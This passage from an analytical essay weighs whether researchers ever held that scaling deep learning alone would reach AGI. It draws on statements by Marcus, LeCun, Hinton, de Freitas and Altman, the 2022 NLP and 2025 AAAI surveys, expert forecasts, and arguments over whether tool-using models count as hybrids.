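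De Freitas is a clear counterexample on the broad reading, because he was a deep learning researcher who named AGI and ruled out the supplement to deep learning that Marcus favours. He is a weaker one on the scaling reading, because a new memory design is a new idea, even though de Freitas called it a scaling problem. Whether he believed in "scaling alone" depends on how large an idea must be to count as something other than scaling.

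In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Marcus named the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but conceded that the name was "not entirely fair", since de Freitas knew that "you can't just make the models bigger and hope for success". Later that year, Marcus dropped the concession and summarized de Freitas as arguing that AI "just needs more data, more efficiencies, bigger servers". That summary leaves out the research on memory.

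Marcus also called the view "extremely popular", but other things he wrote in 2022 make it harder to judge how popular it was. In May he quoted Murray Shanahan, a colleague of de Freitas at DeepMind, who had looked at Gato and doubted that a larger version would generalise as well as people do. In June he protested that Alexander had made him look like a lone crank, when "loads of people" doubted that scaling would reach AGI. He cited a new paper on testing language models, whose 442 authors called for "new approaches, rather than scale alone". A popular view can have many critics, so Marcus did not contradict himself. But he described a divided field, in which both he and LeCun could easily find people whose views supported their claims.

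The exchange with Alexander suggests that the disagreement is better described in probabilities. Alexander, who was not a deep learning researcher, put the chance that AI would need a paradigm shift at 60%, and Marcus put it at 90%. Alexander gave a 34% chance that symbol manipulation would be necessary, and Marcus gave 80%. Marcus put the chance of reaching AGI with scaling and the existing kinds of network below 20%. So even he did not give the position he attacked a probability of zero, and someone who thinks it has an even chance of being right has not "claimed" it in the sense that LeCun's reply requires.

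### Sam Altman: "Deep learning worked"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote the most widely read statement of confidence in deep learning, *The Intelligence Age* (2024). He attributed the progress of AI to deep learning, predictable scaling and ever larger resources, and thought superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days". He wrote that deep learning "worked, got predictably better with scale", and then added "That's really it", in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*.

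Altman is an executive with computing power to pay for, and he wrote more than six years after Marcus's paper, so he fails the first and last questions. He clearly had general intelligence in mind, but it is less certain whether he excluded other techniques. He was explaining why AI had come so far, and a method that has worked up to now may still need to be combined with others later. Still, he stressed the need for much more computing power, which comes close to the scaling reading.

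One sentence of Altman's essay bears directly on Marcus's argument. Altman wrote that humanity had found an algorithm that could learn "any distribution of data", or really the "underlying 'rules'" that produce the data. Marcus had granted something like the first half in 2018, when he wrote that with infinite data and computing power there "might be little need for any other technique". His objection concerned cases unlike the training data, such as the odd numbers his 1997 networks got wrong because they had not learned the rule behind the examples. Altman's remark about rules therefore asserts what Marcus denied, but Altman made it in brackets and did not argue for it in the passage quoted.

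### What a later claim can show about 2018

LeCun's "nobody claims" is in the present tense, so later statements like Hinton's interview and de Freitas's thread cannot show that it was false in 2018. People change their minds when they see new results. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and Gato in 2022, and a researcher who concluded from them that deep learning would be enough might not have thought so when Marcus posted his paper.

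A later statement is better evidence if the speaker describes an earlier belief, as de Freitas did. In the same thread he endorsed Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who argued in *The Bitter Lesson*, by Marcus's summary, that only more data, processed more effectively, has ever advanced AI. De Freitas added that he had learned this lesson from Hinton "a decade ago", or around 2012. If he remembered correctly, some leading researchers had a strong faith in scale well before 2018. But people's memories of having been right early are not very reliable, and someone can have faith in scale without believing that it will produce AGI.

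There is only weak evidence from 2018 that anyone claimed deep learning alone would reach AGI. Language Log's *All problems are not solved*, an academic blog post that cites Marcus's paper, describes a "modern view" of deep learning as a philosopher's stone that "solves all algorithmic problems", but attributes it to no one. That January, Synced quoted a Reddit user who said that reading the paper had left him "more convinced DL is the future", but he could have meant many things by that. Marcus himself had blamed the popular press. A statement from someone at OpenAI or DeepMind between 2015 and 2018 would be stronger evidence, since both laboratories were openly pursuing AGI. Marcus's paper contains none, which weakens his case but does not prove that nobody there believed it, because researchers can work on an idea for years without announcing that they believe in it.

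The later claims do count against anyone who repeats the retort after they appeared. The retort stopped being true on the broad reading in November 2020, when one of the three best-known people in the field said the opposite in a major magazine. By the middle of May 2022, de Freitas, a senior researcher at DeepMind, had also said something very close to the scaling reading. About a month later, Browning and LeCun published their sentence about what "everyone" in deep learning agrees on. De Freitas could have accepted that sentence if it meant only that a human-like machine must be able to use symbols, since he thought big networks already could. He would have rejected their other claim, that scaling up is not enough.

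## What surveys and recent AI systems show

Two leading researchers, Hinton and de Freitas, came to believe deep learning would reach AGI, at least on the broad reading. Surveys are better evidence of how common that belief was than the views of two people. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 matter more than anyone's opinion in judging whether it is true.

### The 2022 survey of language researchers

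The most useful survey dates from May and June 2022, when de Freitas was declaring the game over and Browning and LeCun were writing about what "everyone" in deep learning agrees on. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which builds programs to handle human language, whether they agreed with a list of contested statements. They reported the answers of 327 people, about 5% of those who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

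One statement in the survey was that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP, given the computing power and data that could exist this century. Only 17% of respondents agreed, even weakly, but on average they guessed that 47% of their colleagues would. This was the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual agreement.

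The statement is close to the scaling reading of "deep learning alone", except that it is about language and not AGI. A machine with general intelligence could presumably solve the language problems too, so anyone who expected scaling to produce AGI should have agreed with it. Probably no more than 17% of this group, therefore, believed the scaling reading. LeCun said "nobody", but 17% of the group is about 50 people.

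The survey did not test the interpretation of "deep learning" as supervised learning only. By 2022 the largest language models learned mainly by predicting the next word of unlabelled text, so the survey's "existing techniques" already included the self-supervised learning that LeCun had recommended in 2018.

Another statement was closer to Marcus's position, and 51% of respondents agreed with it: that strong assumptions designed by experts, such as symbolic systems, would be necessary to solve some important NLP problems. They sided with Marcus on whether people must build such machinery in, and the rest sided with LeCun. Someone who rejects built-in machinery need not think that deep learning is enough, but many more respondents could believe that on the broad reading than on the scaling one.

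### What the wrong guesses say about a strawman

The gap between 17% and 47% supports LeCun because belief in scaling was much rarer than its reputation suggested. But if Marcus was attacking a strawman, he seems to have done so in good faith, because much of the field shared his mistake. The respondents worked in the field, met their colleagues at conferences and had no reason to make them look foolish, yet they estimated that nearly half of them believed in scaling.

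Michael and colleagues warned that researchers who misjudge what their readers believe waste effort writing papers to defend "what is thought to be a provocative position" when most of those readers already accept it. LeCun could have made the same criticism of Marcus's 2018 paper.

The survey may have missed some believers in scaling. Of the respondents, 73% worked in universities and 22% in industry, and the researchers most committed to scaling tended to work at the few companies that could afford to try it. 82% of respondents expected industry to produce the most widely cited research of the next ten years. Most of a field's money can still go toward an idea that only 17% of its researchers believe. The survey also took place a few months before ChatGPT's release and four years after LeCun's exchanges with Marcus, so it is only indirect evidence of what researchers thought in 2018.

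### The AAAI survey of 2025

A later survey asked 475 people directly about AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence conducted it for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds of those questioned were academics and about a fifth were students. Thomas Dietterich, who had called Marcus's paper disappointing in 2018, was one of the 24 researchers on the report's panel.

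According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76% of the 475 respondents to an AAAI survey thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. But AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, for example, and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots. The 76% may therefore be a share of a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI.

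This is strong evidence that the scaling reading was a minority view in 2025. Fortune (2025) likewise noted that most academics in the field seemed to agree with LeCun, who had said the month before that simply scaling up language models would not reach human-level AI.

The figure is little evidence for or against the broad reading, because the question covered only "current" approaches. Hinton could have answered "unlikely" and still expected a few more breakthroughs like the transformer to be enough. Some accounts omit this distinction. For example, Brodsky wrote in *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM that apparently describes the same survey, that most of the researchers believe "deep learning alone isn't enough", although AAAI's question was about scaling up current approaches.

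AAAI came closer to the broad reading when it asked how large a share of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. About 62% of those who answered said at least half, and 38% said a quarter or less. The exact numbers deserve little weight because it is hard to say what "half symbolic" would mean for a real system. The sample also leaned towards specialists, since 79% of the people who chose the questions on reasoning said the topic was relevant to their own research. Still, most of them clearly expected symbols to play a large part, as Marcus did.

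### How well experts have forecast AI

The closest survey from 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers when AGI might arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, 2050 as the likeliest midpoint. The published highlights do not cover whether the experts expected deep learning to be enough, so they cannot be used to update AAAI's figure.

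The same panel's other forecasts are a reason not to treat expert doubt as proof. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the panel generally expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who were warning that superintelligence was close.

Experts already seem to have underestimated how fast AI is improving at software tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by the time a human expert would need. In spring 2026, the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected the best model at the end of the year to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Fast progress does not show that scaling alone is enough, since new ideas can also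 make AI advance quickly. But the experts' apparent underestimate is a reason for caution in citing the 76% as evidence that scaling will fail.

### Three of Marcus's concerns today

Marcus's paper gives more specific predictions to check. He wrote in 2018 that deep learning "lacks a mechanism for learning abstractions through explicit, verbal definition", and invented the word "schmister" to illustrate the point. He contrasted this limitation with his own 1999 experiment, in which seven-month-old babies learned an abstract rule from a few unlabelled examples in two minutes.

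Language models have largely overcome this weakness. A user can define a new word in one sentence, and the model will use it correctly in the next. Developers also use short written principles to shape how models behave. AAAI gave the example of an instruction to choose the response that sounds most like a peaceful, ethical and wise person, and remarked that only five years earlier most AI researchers "would have laughed" at the idea. AAAI added that such methods tend to be extremely brittle, so a model that can apply a rule may not apply it every time. The learning is also temporary, because a definition in a conversation does not change the network's connections. Unlike a child who learns what a schmister is, the model loses the word when the conversation ends unless someone stores the text and supplies it again.

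Marcus was right that training takes a lot of data. Language models still need an enormous amount of text, petabytes (millions of gigabytes) according to AAAI's report. But his concern is now mostly wrong about using a trained model, which can often take on a new task from an instruction with few or no examples.

In July 2026, LeCun argued in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina reported. He used this comparison to argue for learning from video. The chapter on embodied AI in AAAI's report partly disagrees, arguing that a machine that learns only from video cannot learn how to act, because video doesn't show what the machine's own actions would have caused.

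The third concern was open-ended inference, or drawing conclusions that go beyond what a text states. In 2018 Marcus asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and how best to free a rope from the spokes of a bicycle. "No training set will tell us that," he wrote of the bicycle, adding that as far as he knew nobody had tried to tackle this kind of common sense with deep learning. A good chatbot now answers such questions easily. But the training text may have grown so large that it contains something similar to almost any everyday question, so a better test is a problem whose answer nobody had written down.

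The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, has new problems every year and requires full proofs. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard.

Olympiad problems resemble older ones in style, so a model can use familiar techniques, but it still has to combine them into an argument it has not seen. The proofs also depend on variables and logical rules, which Marcus had thought networks handled badly.

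Mathematics is a favourable case, because a proof is either right or wrong and a model can check its steps. A model can't check its answer this way when it works out what a character in a novel intends, which is another of Marcus's examples. But Marcus claimed in 2018 that no deep learning system came close to human accuracy in open-ended inference, and by 2026 that claim is badly out of date.

### Are models that use tools hybrids?

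Many current systems write and run programs, search through possible solutions, or use software that checks proofs. Marcus argues that this makes them hybrids, so their success supports his view that deep learning needs to be combined with symbolic methods.

Marcus's 1997 experiment shows why the argument is persuasive. His small networks could not copy odd numbers because they had trained only on even ones. A current model can write a one-line program that returns whatever number it receives, and that program will copy 15 as reliably as 14. The interpreter that runs the program is a classical symbol-manipulation system, which people designed to apply explicit rules to variables. The interpreter does the copying, so the network has not solved the problem in its own connections.

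Defenders of deep learning reply that the network itself learned to write and use the symbols. Nobody gave it rules for deciding when a program would help, what the program should contain or what to do with the result. De Freitas made much the same point about large networks in 2022, and the argument fits Hinton's guess that symbols exist outside the head. A mathematician needs paper for a long calculation, but we don't conclude that the paper is part of her brain.

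*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents the case for scaling as a case for current architectures with "appropriate scaffolding", which includes tool use. Marcus would say that this scaffolding is the supplement he had asked for, so he and the advocates of scaling can each count the same success as support for their view.

One way to assess each tool's role is to ask what the system could still do without it. Lean, for example, is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If Lean only checks a finished proof, removing it leaves the proof unchanged but makes people less certain of it, which gives Marcus little support. He would have more support if a developer used Lean during training to reward the network for correct proofs, because the symbolic program would then have helped shape the network.

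The use of code interpreters supports Marcus better. Without an interpreter, a model could not reliably test a conjecture on a million cases, so the network is not enough by itself for such work. Search could support either side, depending on whether it is learned or programmed. A network that writes out an attempt, detects a mistake and starts again is using a form of search that it learned. If programmers wrote the procedure that keeps track of the attempts, as they did for DeepMind's Go programs, the system contains a classical part.

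Tool use also weakens Browning and LeCun's 2022 objection that gradient descent cannot train a system through a module that follows strict symbolic rules. With reinforcement learning, developers can still teach a model to use such a module well. They let the model write a program, run it and give an answer, then reward the whole attempt if the answer is right. The training adjusts the network to make successful attempts more likely, without passing a gradient through the interpreter.

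By Marcus's definition, a model with an interpreter is a hybrid, but this supports his argument less than the label suggests. He recommended hybrids in 2018 because he doubted that networks could acquire variables and rules on their own, and a model that writes correct programs has learned to work with both. Even LeCun now grants that language models handle sequences of symbols well, according to Dina. He thinks they lack an understanding of the physical world.

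### The 2026 dispute about whether AGI has arrived

Some researchers think AI systems have already reached AGI or come close. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that models such as ChatGPT had achieved "the most important parts" of it. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for systems of cooperating agents rather than a single, ever larger model, quotes their claim as an opposing view and replies that very few researchers firmly accept that AGI has arrived.

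In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning professor at NYU, wrote that AI had passed a common-sense notion of AGI. LeCun replied by pointing to robots and self-driving cars. He had used driving in the same way in 2021. The example is relevant to intelligence because it concerns learning, not just movement. A person who cannot move is no less intelligent, but a machine that needs vastly more practice than a teenager to learn to drive seems to lack some of the flexibility that "general" implies. The chapter on embodied AI in AAAI's 2025 report also says that nobody could yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. But it suggests that the field might already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks, which is a more hopeful view than LeCun's.

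Wilson and LeCun can agree about what current systems do and still disagree about AGI, because Wilson appeals to common sense and LeCun insists that AGI must handle the physical world. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition would exclude LeCun's examples because it covers only non-physical work. It still sets a very high bar. A system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

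Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses a lower bar he calls "Minimal AGI", roughly a machine that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. For years he has given it about a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Legg is far more optimistic than the institute's median expert, but his forecast implies that AI had not reached even this lower bar when he made it.
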